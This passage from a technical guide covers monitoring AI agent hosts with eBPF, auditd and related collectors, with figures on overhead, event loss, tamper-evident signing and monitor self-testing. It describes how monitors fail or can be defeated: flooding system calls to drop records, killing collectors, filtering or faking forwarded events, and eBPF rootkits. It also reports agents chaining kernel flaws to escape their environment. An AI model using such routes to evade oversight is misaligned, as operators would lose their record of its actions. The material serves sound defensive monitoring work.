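The audit system would handle this build less well. A general rule on `openat` could produce several hundred thousand records a second. Once the queue was full, each event would also have to wait for auditd, so the time per event would no longer be a fixed microsecond.

### Training jobs and model servers

*Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (Morris, Mistreanu and Louie, 2026) used `strace` to count the system calls of six training jobs. The busiest job made about 12 million calls while training an image model for ten passes over 118,000 pictures. About 6 million were `read` and 4 million were `lseek`, which moves the position in a file. Nearly all came from worker processes that load the pictures. Logging inside the main Python process recorded only about 13 file operations for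 the same job.

At 1 microsecond per call, recording all 12 million calls would take 12 seconds of processor time, or 0.3% of one core if the job ran for an hour. The delay to training could be smaller, because the workers load data ahead of time and Morris and colleagues found that computation, not data loading, limited the speed. Recording would slow the job noticeably only if the workers were already barely loading data fast enough for the GPU. Leaving out `read` and `lseek` would remove more than 80% of the events and still show which pictures the job opened.

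Morris and colleagues didn't compare their traced jobs with untraced ones, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a security recorder slows a training job or a model server. The nearest figures come from performance tools:

- Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure*, measured a processor overhead of 1.21% on a machine with four A100 GPUs. Their tool sampled 100 times a second, and the workload was a synthetic test of communication between the GPUs, not a full training job.
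- *ProfInfer* (2026) describes an eBPF profiler for language models that slowed inference by 2.2 to 4.0% on small ARM boards. It collects detailed timings from inside the inference program, which a security monitor doesn't need.
- *tf-Darshan* (2020) describes file tracing in user space for TensorFlow training. Its overhead rose with the number of files, and much of it came after tracing stopped, when the tool gathered its results.

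None of these tools kept a security record, so their percentages don't apply directly to tools that do. The event rate is a better starting point for estimating the slowdown on a model server. If a server streams 50 words a second to each of 200 users and makes a system call for every word, it makes 10,000 calls a second. Recording them all at 1 microsecond each would take 1% of one core's time. Recording only new connections would take far less.

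### Measuring a monitor in place

The slowdown depends heavily on the event rate, so an operator should measure it on the intended workload. With `kernel.bpf_stats_enabled=1`, the kernel records how many times each eBPF program runs and its total run time, which `bpftool prog show` prints as `run_cnt` and `run_time_ns`. If a program ran 1.2 million times in a minute and took 0.3 seconds in total, it averaged 250 nanoseconds per run and used 0.5% of one core. Collecting these statistics adds time to every run, so eBPF Docs' *BPF ENABLE STATS* advises against leaving it on permanently in production.

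These counters leave out the time spent reaching the program, such as handling a kprobe's interrupt, and all the collector's work. The operator can read the collector's processor time from its cgroup. To measure how much the workload slows down, they also need to time it with and without the monitor.

To measure a monitor's overhead on an agent, it is better to replay the commands saved from one session than to run the agent again. In the AgentCgroup study, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Code the same task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the model chose a different solution each time. An overhead of 2 or 3% would be impossible to detect in three such runs.

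## When are events lost, and can loss be prevented?

A collector loses events when they arrive faster than it can handle them for long enough to fill the buffer. If the buffer holds *B* bytes, each record takes *s* bytes, events arrive at a rate of *a* per second and the collector handles *c* per second, the buffer is full after

*B* / (*s* × (*a* − *c*)) seconds.

Suppose an agent's test suite produces 300,000 events a second and the collector can handle 200,000. A 16 MB buffer fills in about one second with 175-byte records, or about nine seconds with 17-byte records. If the agent then waits half a minute for its model to respond, the collector can catch up, but a long enough burst will fill any buffer.

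When a burst of events fills an eBPF ring buffer, the buffer rejects new records, so the log contains the start of the burst but has gaps after that. According to *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), ftrace, the kernel's built-in tracer, silently overwrites the oldest records when its buffer is full, so a burst can erase whatever came just before it. The audit system first makes the process generating the events wait.

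### What a complete record cost auditd and sysdig

Sekar and colleagues tested this choice on a two-core machine with 8 GB of memory. They set auditd and Sysdig's tracing tool, sysdig, to log 80 system calls, including every read and write. One workload was postmark, which imitates a mail server's file operations, and the other was a script that ran `echo` repeatedly. Both made a known number of calls, so the researchers could count the missing ones. They also added pauses to the workloads to find out how slowly events had to arrive for each tool to record them all.

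Auditd lost no events and needed no pauses because it slowed the workloads itself. The `echo` script took about 5 times as long as normal, and postmark about 8 times as long. Sysdig didn't hold the workloads back, and it dropped events it couldn't handle. It captured everything only when pauses made the workloads about 3 times slower. CamFlow, the research system with a modified kernel, needed even longer pauses.

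| Tool | Slowdown needed for a complete record | Log from 3 minutes of postmark | Records still in memory when the workload stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | About 8 times for postmark, 5 for `echo` | 26 GB | 79,067 for postmark, 87,963 for `echo` |
| sysdig | About 3 times | 9 GB | 51,955 and 70,164 |
| CamFlow | About 16 times for postmark, 8 for `echo` | 41 GB | 435,000 and 280,000 |

Auditd's log is so large because auditd writes about 850 bytes of text for each system call, compared with 175 for sysdig. Sekar and colleagues point out that even a tenth of sysdig's rate would exceed 400 GB a day. These figures are extreme because postmark does little except handle files and the tools logged every read and write. Rules that cover only program starts, file opens and connections would produce far less.

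In later tests on a 12-core machine, sysdig kept up with most of a Linux kernel build but lost about 60% of the events from postmark. In the worst case, it lost more than 95%. The tests used sysdig's kernel module, which the researchers chose because it was faster than the eBPF version.

Tracee and Tetragon did worse, losing about 90% of the postmark events and a significant share of those from the kernel build, which is probably the closest of these workloads to a coding agent's heaviest work. Sekar and colleagues had written their own Tetragon policy, so they repeated the postmark run with an example policy that comes with the tool, and the loss was essentially the same. They suspect that Tetragon's developers never meant it for continuous logging of system calls. Its records are large and repeat details such as the parent process and the full command line. These tests don't show that a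 narrow policy would lose events.

### How eAudit keeps up

eAudit, the eBPF collector that Sekar and colleagues built, lost nothing in any of their seven workloads, on 1 to 12 cores. One of the seven was a program that did nothing but read and write, at about 17 million system calls a second.

Small records are part of the explanation. An eAudit record averages 17 bytes in the postmark test. A single byte identifies the kind of event, small numbers take one byte instead of eight, and each record holds only the three lowest bytes of its timestamp. A separate record supplies the rest of the timestamp whenever it changes, about every 16 milliseconds. To test whether size mattered, the researchers padded the records with unused bytes. The padding made little difference on one or two cores, but on 12 cores the slowdown grew about elevenfold as the records approached the size of sysdig's, and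 eAudit began to lose events.

eAudit also limits how often it uses the ring buffer. All cores share that buffer, so adding a message takes time to coordinate, and waking the collector to read it takes more. eAudit therefore gathers events in a small cache on each core, which needs no coordination, and passes them on as one message. It wakes the collector only after a set number of messages. Without the caches, eAudit lost up to 60% of events. With 18 events per message it lost none, and the default is 100 events per message.

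Bigger batches save time, but they also leave more events in memory, where an intruder could erase them. On a machine with *N* cores, the buffering time per event is

*O* = (*t<sub>q</sub>* + *t<sub>s</sub>*/*w*) / *p*,

and the largest number of events in memory is

*L* = (*N* + *w*) × *p*,

because each core's cache can hold *p* events and up to *w* messages can be waiting in the ring buffer. Sekar and colleagues give the two aims equal weight by minimising the product:

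*O* × *L* = (*t<sub>q</sub>* + *t<sub>s</sub>*/*w*)(*N* + *w*) = *N t<sub>q</sub>* + *t<sub>s</sub>* + *w t<sub>q</sub>* + *N t<sub>s</sub>*/*w*.

The batch size *p* has cancelled out, and only *w t<sub>q</sub>* and *N t<sub>s</sub>*/*w* depend on *w*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*w* = √(*N t<sub>s</sub>*/*t<sub>q</sub>*).

Suppose a machine has 12 cores and waking the collector takes three times as long as adding a message. Then *w* is √36, or 6. With *p* = 100, at most (12 + 6) × 100 = 1,800 events are in memory.

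On their 12-core machine, the researchers measured 0.77 microseconds for *t<sub>q</sub>* and 2.85 for *t<sub>s</sub>*, which gives a *w* of about 6.7. Values from 5 to 10 worked about equally well, and they set the default to 8. Batching saves much more time than tuning *w*. If eAudit handled every event separately, buffering alone would take about 3.7 microseconds per event, limiting it to fewer than 300,000 events a second. With the default settings, buffering takes about 0.01 microseconds per event.

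eAudit still slows the workload. Its own processor use was only 4 to 5% of what postmark and the `echo` script used, compared with 57 to 65% for sysdig. But across all seven workloads, the elapsed time rose by 18% on average. Three of the seven were designed to make as many system calls as the machine could handle, and without them the average was 5.8%.

It is also unclear how well the design works on larger machines. The caches grow with the number of cores, so a 192-core server with the same ratio of times and the same *p* could have 21,600 events in memory. Sekar and colleagues tested no more than 12 cores and say that bigger processors may need several ring buffers or a parallel collector.

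There is some evidence that the method works on other hardware. Althaus and colleagues adapted it for Android phones, where it recorded 33% more system calls than ftrace and lowered scores on Geekbench, a general speed test, by at most 3.6%. The comparison with ftrace doesn't show that the method recorded every call.

### Records that an intruder can still erase

If an intruder gains administrator rights and kills the collector, every record still in memory is lost. These records, called the tampering window, may include evidence of the break-in itself. Sekar and colleagues measured the window by stopping a workload at a random moment and counting the records that the tool wrote afterward (last column of the table above). A longer queue helps prevent loss during bursts but can make the window larger.

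This method underestimates very small windows, so eAudit's collector itself counted the events that had happened but were not yet on disk. The average was 426 events with a single-core workload and 1,007 with 12 cores. Sysdig's averages on the same workloads were about 35,000 and 188,000. At its write speed, sysdig would have needed 35 to 188 milliseconds to clear that backlog, compared with about 1 millisecond for eAudit.

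A few hundred system calls may be enough to attack the log, according to earlier research cited by Sekar and colleagues. eAudit therefore gives each type of system call a weight and empties a core's cache as soon as the total weight reaches a threshold. By default, one `execve`, `setuid`, `kill` or `ptrace` is enough to reach it. Each fork or file rename counts for an eighth as much, and reads and writes count for very little. Nothing stays in the cache for longer than about 16 milliseconds. In the tests, fewer than four of the most critical events were in memory on average.

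Sekar and colleagues compared these numbers with privilege-escalation attacks in a public data set and judged that the few important events still in memory would not be enough to carry out any of them, though they accept that such an attack remains possible. The measurements cover only records in memory, not the log on disk.

### The 2026 comparison of whole tools

Houssel and colleagues ran eAudit and four systems that build provenance graphs through the same network, file and process workloads they had used to compare hooks. Each tool had its own virtual machine with Fedora 35 and kept its default settings. For every workload they chose one kind of event with a known count, such as 50,000 process creations, and calculated

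loss = (1 − events recorded / events expected) × 100%.

| Tool | What it produces | Loss | Increase in processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit | A plain stream of system calls | None | 5.9% for network, 12% for files |
| SPADE | A graph built from auditd's records | 91 to 99% | 13.4% for processes |
| CamFlow | A graph, using a modified kernel | 95 to 96% in two workloads, none for processes | 55% for network, 45% for files |
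| ConProv | A graph, from only 9 places in the kernel | More than 97% | |

ProvBPF, the fourth graph-building system, also lost most events in most workloads. CamFlow still produced the largest graphs because it represents every network packet as a separate item, so a graph's size is not evidence that it is complete.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since eAudit doesn't build a graph. When recording agents, it is safer to save the plain events first and build the graph later from the stored log, when a delay no longer causes records to be lost.

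Houssel and colleagues also benchmarked general-purpose capture agents, a group that includes Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon. They report large logs and considerable event loss when such tools monitor many system calls, which agrees with the results from 2024. They don't treat these agents as direct competitors of the graph-building systems, because people normally run the agents for limited periods.

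The two studies got different results for CamFlow. In 2024 it captured the `echo` script completely only when the script ran 8 times slower, while in 2026 it lost nothing in the same kind of test at full speed. The machines were very different, and the percentage of events lost on one machine is evidently of little use for predicting the loss on another.

### Why the results for auditd disagree

The disagreement over the audit system is larger. A third study, *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), adds to it with the finding that the audit system lost about 99% of events.

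| Study | Set-up | Where the researchers counted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | Ubuntu 22.04 directly on the hardware, best settings they could find | auditd's log | None |
| Houssel and colleagues | Fedora 35 in a virtual machine, default settings | SPADE's output | 91 to 99% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Ubuntu 18.04 on physical and virtual machines, queue of 77,000 messages | Events the audit system processed | 99.1 to 99.6% |

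The waiting time is the most likely explanation for Jiang and colleagues' result. Their test program made up to 1.6 million system calls a second on each core. It could hardly have reached that speed if the kernel had made it wait for auditd, so the kernel was probably discarding records. A waiting time of 0 would cause this, but the paper gives only the queue length. Parmar (2017) reported that `auditctl` in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.3 rejected the option for setting the waiting time, even though the manual page and the sample rules included it.

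SPADE adds more places where records can be lost. Auditd passes records to other programs through another queue, and SPADE then has to parse the text and build its graph. If SPADE falls behind, records can be lost at that queue even though auditd's own log file is complete. Houssel and colleagues counted only the final output of this process.

The default settings may also have contributed, because the kernel's default queue holds only 64 records. A slower disk in the virtual machine may have contributed too. The workloads are a less likely cause because both studies used postmark and the `echo` script, although the file sizes may have differed.

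SPADE's 13.4% overhead is processor time, and a process uses none while it sleeps, so the figure doesn't show whether the workload had to wait. It also isn't comparable with the slowdowns of 5 and 8 times in the 2024 study, which are elapsed time.

Nobody has established which stage lost SPADE's records. It would be fairly easy to find out by comparing, for a single run, the kernel's count of lost records with the number of process creations in auditd's log and in SPADE's graph. The 91 to 99% loss is a good reason not to run SPADE with its defaults on a busy machine, but until someone makes that comparison, the loss can't be attributed to auditd. The 2024 study does show that auditd can keep a complete record of a heavy workload if the operator accepts a severe slowdown.

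### When one busy process crowds out another

Jiang and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit either choice with an unprivileged process that makes a very large number of system calls. If the monitor drops records under load, these calls make it lose the evidence of whatever the attacker does next. If the monitor makes processes wait, or takes more processor time to keep up, the calls slow everyone else on the machine.

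The first attack was tested on a web server with two applications. Twenty simulated visitors kept one application busy for a few minutes. The attacker then broke into the other application and opened a connection to control it. The attack counted as a success if the log contained nothing about that connection. It succeeded in all 120 attempts against the audit system, all 120 against sysdig, and 107 of 120 against LTTng, a tracing tool that uses a kernel module. Putting the applications in separate cgroups with their own processor limits barely helped, because the bottleneck was the shared collector and the busy application never exceeded its limit.

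Making processes wait also harmed other applications. Jiang and colleagues modified sysdig so that a process paused whenever its event buffer was full. When one application produced a flood of events, the other application's performance fell by as much as 83.7%, again despite separate processor limits.

When several agents share a host, one that compiles a large project can also push out another's records without malicious intent, and a compromised agent could start such a build on purpose.

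Jiang and colleagues' NoDrop system gives every thread its own buffer. When the buffer is full or the thread exits, the kernel pauses the thread and runs a small piece of code in the thread's memory to write out the records before the thread continues. This work counts against the thread's processor allowance, so a busy process mainly slows itself. Because the recording code shares memory with a possibly hostile program, NoDrop places the code at a random address and uses a hardware feature to stop the program from accessing it.

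NoDrop lost no events in the tests, and none of the 120 attacks succeeded. Compared with an unmonitored system, it slowed applications by 6.58% on average and basic operating-system operations by 35%, about the same as sysdig. Programs that mostly compute slowed by less than 2%, but postmark slowed by 19 to 31%. On a 32-core virtual machine, sysdig slowed postmark by only 8.6% because its collector could use an idle core.

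NoDrop needs its own kernel module and adds a system call, so it is harder to install and maintain than an eBPF program. A thread's records also stay in the kernel until the buffer fills or the thread ends, so a long-running harness that generates few events could leave evidence in memory for some time. NoDrop keeps events from being crowded out but does not prevent tampering.

Operators who can't install it can get some of the same isolation by giving each agent a virtual machine with its own collector. Separate buffers on a shared kernel are less effective, because the agents still compete for the collector's time.

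### Bigger buffers and fewer records

Larger buffers alone didn't prevent event loss. Jiang and colleagues raised the buffers in sysdig and LTTng to 768 MB per core, the most their machines could take without crashing. Under the heaviest load on 32 cores, sysdig still lost about 88% of events and LTTng about half. Increasing the buffer from 8 to 768 MB also cut the rate at which the test program could make calls by 35%.

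Condensing records inside the kernel can hold up applications if the method is too slow. Jiang and colleagues tried a published algorithm that removes redundant events. It eliminated more than 70% of them but could process only about 2,000 events a second on each core, so the applications spent most of their time waiting for it.

A simpler method works for predictable programs. Bansal and colleagues first record a program's normal behaviour as templates, which are sequences of system calls with their arguments and usual timing. Their modified kernel then writes a single record each time the program follows a template, and logs any departure in full. This reduced the log for autopilot software by up to 93%.

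Bansal and colleagues designed the method for control systems that repeat the same tasks for years. A model server might be regular enough to benefit, but an agent that writes new commands for every request would rarely match a template. For agents, leaving out events that nobody will need is more practical. If the operator doesn't need byte counts, not recording reads and writes removes most of the load.

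### Measuring loss on a working machine

An operator can detect loss with a counter, but eBPF's ring buffer doesn't keep one. The eBPF program has to increment a total in a map each time a record doesn't fit in the buffer, and the collector should save that total in the log. It is worth checking that a ready-made tool reports drops before relying on it.

For the audit system, the `lost` counter from `auditctl -s` serves the same purpose. Running `auditctl --reset-lost` before a test sets it back to zero (*auditctl(8)*). `auditctl -s` also prints `backlog`, the number of records currently waiting. An operator on the linux-audit mailing list (2020) described alerts for too many lost records per second and for a backlog above 75% of its limit. Because `backlog` is a snapshot, a check every ten seconds can miss a one-second burst, but any records lost in that burst are still included in `lost`,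 which is cumulative.

The same operator also planned to monitor the waiting-time counter. It comes from a 2020 kernel patch by Englander, in *[PATCH v3] audit*, who had first proposed printing a warning instead. Grubb, in *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, suggests clearing the counter from time to time so that it shows any new waiting after a change to the queue-length or waiting-time settings.

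Counters cover only the stage that keeps them, so a complete check needs a workload with a known number of events. With the audit rules for ana's account from earlier, she could run the following loop in a login session:

```
for i in $(seq 1 50000); do /bin/echo "losstest-$i" > /dev/null; done
```

An administrator then counts the results:

```
ausearch -k agent-exec --raw | grep -c 'a1="losstest-'
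```

If 46,500 of the 50,000 events were recorded, the loss is 7%. The numbers in the arguments also show where the gaps are. A long run of missing numbers suggests that a queue overflowed.

A few precautions make the result more reliable:

- Make room for the log. Auditd commonly keeps five files of 8 MB and deletes the oldest, so this test could erase its own records and look like a heavy loss.
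- Wait for the collector to finish before counting. Its processor use drops sharply when it has caught up.
- Run one copy of the loop per core, alongside the agent's normal work. Sysdig lost far more events on many cores than on one.
- Repeat the test with file opens and connections, because a tool can lose different kinds of events at different rates.

Collectors lose events mostly in the busiest moments, so a collector with a low average loss rate can still have a serious gap in its records. A collector that loses 1% of a day's events may have lost everything from the 15 minutes in which an agent did something unusual. An operator can look for such gaps by running a numbered command every second and checking the recorded events for missing numbers.

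The operator can also check for lost events using the existing harness log. Every command it lists should have a matching `execve` in the kernel record. If the harness started 412 programs in a session and the kernel record contains only 409 of them, the operator knows which three to look into and roughly when the gap occurred.

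## Can the monitor and its log be trusted in production?

A log can be unreliable even when the collector keeps up with every event. An intruder may have edited it, or a kernel update may have silently disabled a hook weeks earlier. A trustworthy log needs an uncompromised kernel, a working collector and storage that the workload can't alter.

### When the kernel itself has a flaw

An agent in a container normally has no administrator rights on the host, but a kernel flaw can give it those rights. Researchers disclosed one, Copy Fail, in April 2026. Arges, Zaman and Islam explain in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that an ordinary program could misuse the kernel's encryption interface to write four bytes into the in-memory copy of a file. If that file was a program that runs with administrator rights, everyone who ran it got the altered version. A monitor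 might have recorded the sockets and `splice` calls that led up to the change, but there would have been no `write` to the altered file.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a security company's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by about October. Kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, so most of these are probably useless to an attacker. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and AI agents can find them. *shirudo*, by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, quotes a 2026 incident report in which agents chained several new flaws to gain wider access to the infrastructure around them and reach the internet.

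An intruder who has taken over the host can load a kernel module. Cloudflare's *Linux kernel security tunables everyone should consider adopting* points out that nothing separates a module from the rest of the kernel, so a malicious one can change anything, including what a monitor reports. Records made after the takeover are therefore poor evidence, though earlier ones are still useful if the intruder couldn't reach them.

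### The privileges a collector needs

Linux divides administrator rights into capabilities, and a collector needs several of them. Kernels older than 5.8 lack the first two in the table, so a collector on those kernels needs the much broader `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` instead.

| Capability | Why a collector needs it | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `CAP_BPF` | To load eBPF programs and create maps | Open and alter other tools' maps, if combined with broader rights |
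| `CAP_PERFMON` | To attach programs to tracing hooks and read kernel memory | Read other users' data, including keys |
| `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | To look up other users' processes in `/proc` | Read and change those processes' memory |
| `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | To attach programs to network interfaces | Block or redirect traffic |
| `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` | To run auditd and load its rules | Switch auditing off, unless the rules are locked |

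Many tools request full privileges from the start. Tetragon's quick-start command, for example, runs it in a privileged container that shares the host's PID namespace. This is convenient, but the collector also reads file names and command lines that the agent chose. If a bug in the collector's parsing code let the agent take control of it through a malicious file name, the agent would gain all the collector's privileges. A safer collector loads its eBPF programs, then drops most privileges before reading any events.

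In *Hardening eBPF for runtime security*, Fournier shows what an attacker could do with eBPF. His team at Datadog, a monitoring company, built a demonstration rootkit in 2021 that could hide processes, send data out and survive restarts, all with eBPF programs. Kernel lockdown, a setting that restricts even administrators, now blocks one of the most dangerous functions, which let an eBPF program overwrite the memory of other programs. Datadog's agent also records every use of the `bpf` system call, so operators can investigate newly loaded programs. They should also set `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` so that ordinary users can't load eBPF programs.

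### Sending records to another machine

The simplest way to protect a log is to send each record to another machine as soon as the collector receives it. An intruder on the first machine can't then edit or delete the copies already sent, provided the account that sends them can only add new records.

Forwarding doesn't protect records still in kernel memory or in the sender's queue. The intruder can also block the network or stop the collector, although the log server can detect that records have stopped arriving. A less noticeable attack is to leave the collector running and remove selected events before it sends them, or add made-up harmless ones. The log server can't tell the made-up events from real ones.

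### Signing records inside the kernel

Signing can show that someone altered records before they left the machine. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built Nitro, an eBPF collector that signs each record in the kernel as the event happens. As Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe it, the monitored machine and a trusted auditor start with the same secret state *S* and key *K*. For each record *M<sub>i</sub>*, Nitro updates a short tag *T* and then replaces the key:

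*T* ← Sign(*K*, *M<sub>i</sub>*, *T*)

(*K*, *S*) ← Update(*S*)

Each new tag depends on the previous one, so the final tag covers the whole sequence. The auditor repeats the calculation on the log it receives and compares the result with the final tag. An intruder who gains administrator rights after record 5,000 finds only the current key. The earlier keys are gone, so the intruder can't change record 4,900 and calculate a matching tag.

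Older systems handle the tags differently. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag with every record, which lets an intruder delete the most recent records and restore an old tag as the final one. QuickLog2 prevents this attack by keeping only one tag for the whole log, but a failed check doesn't show which record changed. Nitro occasionally stores an encrypted copy of its current tag. If the tag stored after record 40,000 matches and the one after record 50,000 doesn't, the alteration is between them.

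In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than other logging systems under extreme load and 2 to 10 times better on real applications. It lost almost no events, while the others lost 31 to 98%. If a system signs a record and then drops it because a buffer is full, the auditor's check fails just as it would after tampering, so low loss is especially important here.

Part of Nitro's speed comes from giving each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Zhao and colleagues also added their signing method to eAudit, the collector that lost no events in Sekar and colleagues' tests. The combination was slow and lost many events, so signing is hard to add to an existing collector.

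Signing doesn't stop an intruder from deleting the log. It also can't prove that records made after the takeover are genuine, because the intruder then has the current key and can sign false ones. A crash could also erase the latest tag, which is held in memory, and make it impossible to check records signed after the last stored tag.

### Keeping records in protected hardware

Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, instead try to keep records out of the kernel's reach. Their system, OmniLog, uses processor features that can isolate part of memory even from the operating system: TrustZone on Arm processors and VMX, Intel's support for virtual machines, on x86. When a process makes a system call, the following happens:

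1. The kernel creates a record of the call.
2. It moves the record into the protected memory before it runs the call.
3. The call runs.
4. The protected environment writes the record to a protected disk later, in the background.

The process waits only for step 2, not for the disk. OmniLog also uses about 3,000 processor cycles and 64 bytes per record, compared with about 12,000 cycles and 1 KB for auditd. Across eight programs, including web servers, databases and a browser, OmniLog added 3.2% overhead on Arm and 3.6% on x86 while recording every system call.

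Gandhi and colleagues wanted to record every system call because standard lists of what to audit miss most of an attack. They compared several lists with 164 published kernel exploits and found that, on average, the lists covered only 10 to 15% of an exploit's system calls. Four of the lists covered none of the calls in 60 to 80 of the exploits. Even a perfectly protected log based on such a list may therefore contain nothing about how the intruder got in.

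OmniLog writes to disk in the background and has low measured overhead, which doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' claim that hardware-protected logging is slow because each record must reach storage before the system can continue. Their objection that such systems are impractical on general-purpose and cloud machines is stronger, because a customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't change the software beneath its kernel. OmniLog also relies on the kernel to create the records, so it protects those made before an attacker takes over the kernel but can't ensure that later ones are accurate.

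For most operators of AI agents, sending log records to a separate machine right away probably gives the most protection for the effort. It needs no special kernel or hardware. Signing the records is worth adding if someone may later dispute the evidence.

### Moving a monitor to a different kernel

eBPF developers call the adjustment of field positions at load time CO-RE, for "compile once, run everywhere". If Tetragon can't find the BTF type descriptions that CO-RE needs, it stops with a fatal error, and the operator has to supply a separate file. Datadog supports some older kernels by having its agent work out the positions while running or, as a last resort, by using fixed positions for known versions.

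CO-RE doesn't solve the problem of missing functions, which both kernel developers and compilers can cause. A compiler may add a suffix such as `.isra.0` to a function's name, so a hook that uses the original name fails to attach. It may also inline the function, copying its code into the functions that call it. If it does this in only some places, the hook attaches without an error but misses the inlined calls. Fournier's team prefers functions that the kernel explicitly makes available to modules, because these change less.

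Fastabend and colleagues used a language model to write detectors for 489 kernel vulnerabilities, and 317 of them loaded and passed their tests. Another 89 failed because a kernel module was absent, and 22 failed because the function to hook was inlined or missing. The verifier rejected 34. A normal monitor should fail much less often, because it uses common hooks for files, processes and connections, while these detectors had to hook obscure functions near particular bugs.

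### Failures that leave the collector running

A monitor that won't load is easy to notice. Fournier, drawing on five years of running Datadog's agent, describes several failures that are harder to notice because the collector appears healthy while its record is incomplete or wrong.

| Cause | Effect on the record | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit program runs on a 64-bit kernel | Tracepoints for individual system calls don't fire, so the earlier bpftrace script would miss the program | Use the general system-call tracepoints and check which kind of program made the call |
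| Someone unloads and reloads a kernel module | Hooks on the module's functions are gone | Watch for module changes and attach the hooks again |
| Too many calls are in progress for a return probe | Some results are missing | Raise the probe's limit, and don't make important events depend on results |
| An attacker starts many `connect` calls that never finish | The map of saved arguments fills up, and the monitor can't track new calls | Remove stale entries and watch how full the map is |
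| The collector misses an `execve` | Later events carry the previous program's details | Compare the program file's inode, and reload the details from `/proc` if it differs |

The fourth problem has no perfect solution. A map that discards its least recently used entries can still record new calls when it is full, but Linux's version may discard entries before then.

Collectors also stop outright. In Kubernetes, operators often limit a collector's memory, and the kernel may kill a collector that exceeds its limit. Some eBPF maps allocate memory as they grow, so a busy workload can push the collector over its limit. Datadog mostly allocates its maps in advance to keep memory use predictable. Under its default rules, it also filters out up to 95% of events in the kernel.

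### Conflicts between eBPF tools

In 2022, Datadog's agent disrupted the networks it was supposed to monitor. It attached programs to the same hook on the network interfaces as Cilium, a tool that uses eBPF to connect containers in Kubernetes. Cilium always used the same priority and identifier, and when Datadog's program loaded first, it sometimes got Cilium's identifier. Cilium then replaced Datadog's program with its own, which Datadog's clean-up code later deleted by mistake. Containers lost their network connections, in some cases until someone restarted them.

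Datadog's old default priority could collide with Cilium's, so Datadog changed it to 10, which lets Cilium's programs run first. It also made its clean-up code more cautious. OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, has a similar problem with Cilium but uses the opposite order. *OBI and Cilium compatibility* tells users to give Cilium priority 2 so that OpenTelemetry's programs run first. OpenTelemetry's agent exits with an error if Cilium has priority 1. Both tools can also use TCX, a newer way to attach network programs that avoids the conflict. An operator who runs all three tools should check the order on a test machine first.

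Shirudo can cause a more serious conflict. OpenAI and Cisco launched it on 23 November 2026 to protect running Linux machines from newly discovered flaws until operators can install a patch. It loads signed eBPF programs, called shields, that block an attack while allowing normal requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* reports that Shirudo is a pre-release and needs a specially patched kernel and a TPM 2.0 security chip for production use.

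Bisi (2026) writes in *Shirudo* that once the machine has started, Shirudo lets user-space programs load eBPF code only through signed loaders. Cruzado, in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, reports from the project's interoperability documentation that while Shirudo enforces its controls, Cilium won't start, and Tetragon and Falco's eBPF drivers can't load their programs. Fastabend and colleagues, who presented Shirudo's design, say these restrictions come from a program on the kernel's security hooks that controls every use of the `bpf` call, including by root.

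An operator who installs Shirudo on an agent host could therefore gain protection against kernel flaws but lose the record of what the agent does. Auditd and seccomp don't load their rules through the `bpf` call, so they should still work. But anyone relying on Tetragon or Falco should test Shirudo on a separate machine.

The restriction could eventually make monitors more trustworthy. Root can normally remove an eBPF monitor, for example by deleting its pinned links. LWN's *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering* reports that Christian Brauner, who works on systemd, wants a way to stop anyone from removing eBPF security programs or changing their data. Shirudo is designed to do this for its own programs, and it uses the TPM to keep a history of every load and removal. A recorder packaged and signed for Shirudo could in principle get the same protection. But the signature would only prove who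 approved the program. Cybersecurity360's *Shirudo di OpenAI e Cisco* notes that Shirudo's threat model excludes a stolen signing key and mistakes in a properly signed program.

### Testing the monitor continuously

Monitoring tools differ in how they respond when some of their components can't load. Datadog's agent does not start unless a minimum set of eBPF programs has loaded and attached. The agent from cloudtaser, a small vendor, logs a warning and continues in a weaker mode if its kprobes fail, according to the vendor's *Kernel Compatibility* documentation. Either choice can be reasonable, but an operator who checks only that the process is running won't notice the weaker mode. Datadog's agent also tests itself at start-up and reports the results to a central server.

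After start-up, the collector can send the log server a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals, to show that it is running and can reach the server. The heartbeat should include the number of dropped events and a list of attached programs, because the collector would keep sending heartbeats even if every hook had failed.

A scheduled test event checks the whole route from hook to stored log. The following script starts a program, opens a file and tries to connect to an address reserved for documentation:

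```
#!/bin/sh
# run once a minute inside the agent's container
/bin/echo "monitor-test-$(date +%s)" > /dev/null
cat /srv/monitor-test/marker > /dev/null
curl -s --max-time 2 http://192.0.2.1/ > /dev/null
```

The operator first needs to create the marker file and make sure the container has `curl`. The log server should then receive the marked `echo` command, the file open and the connection attempt every minute. If only the file opens stop arriving, the fault is probably in the file hook or its filter. The script should run in the agent's own container, since a test elsewhere on the host could succeed even if a filter had the wrong cgroup. A 32-bit program is worth adding to the test after a kernel upgrade.

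The alert for missing data has to run on the log server, because a broken collector can't report that it has stopped sending data. An idle agent may produce no events for hours, but the test events still arrive regularly. Three minutes in a row without a test event might be a reasonable threshold, since a brief network fault can delay one or two. An intruder with administrator rights can keep sending the heartbeat and test events while removing everything else, so these checks are much better at finding faults than at catching a careful attacker.

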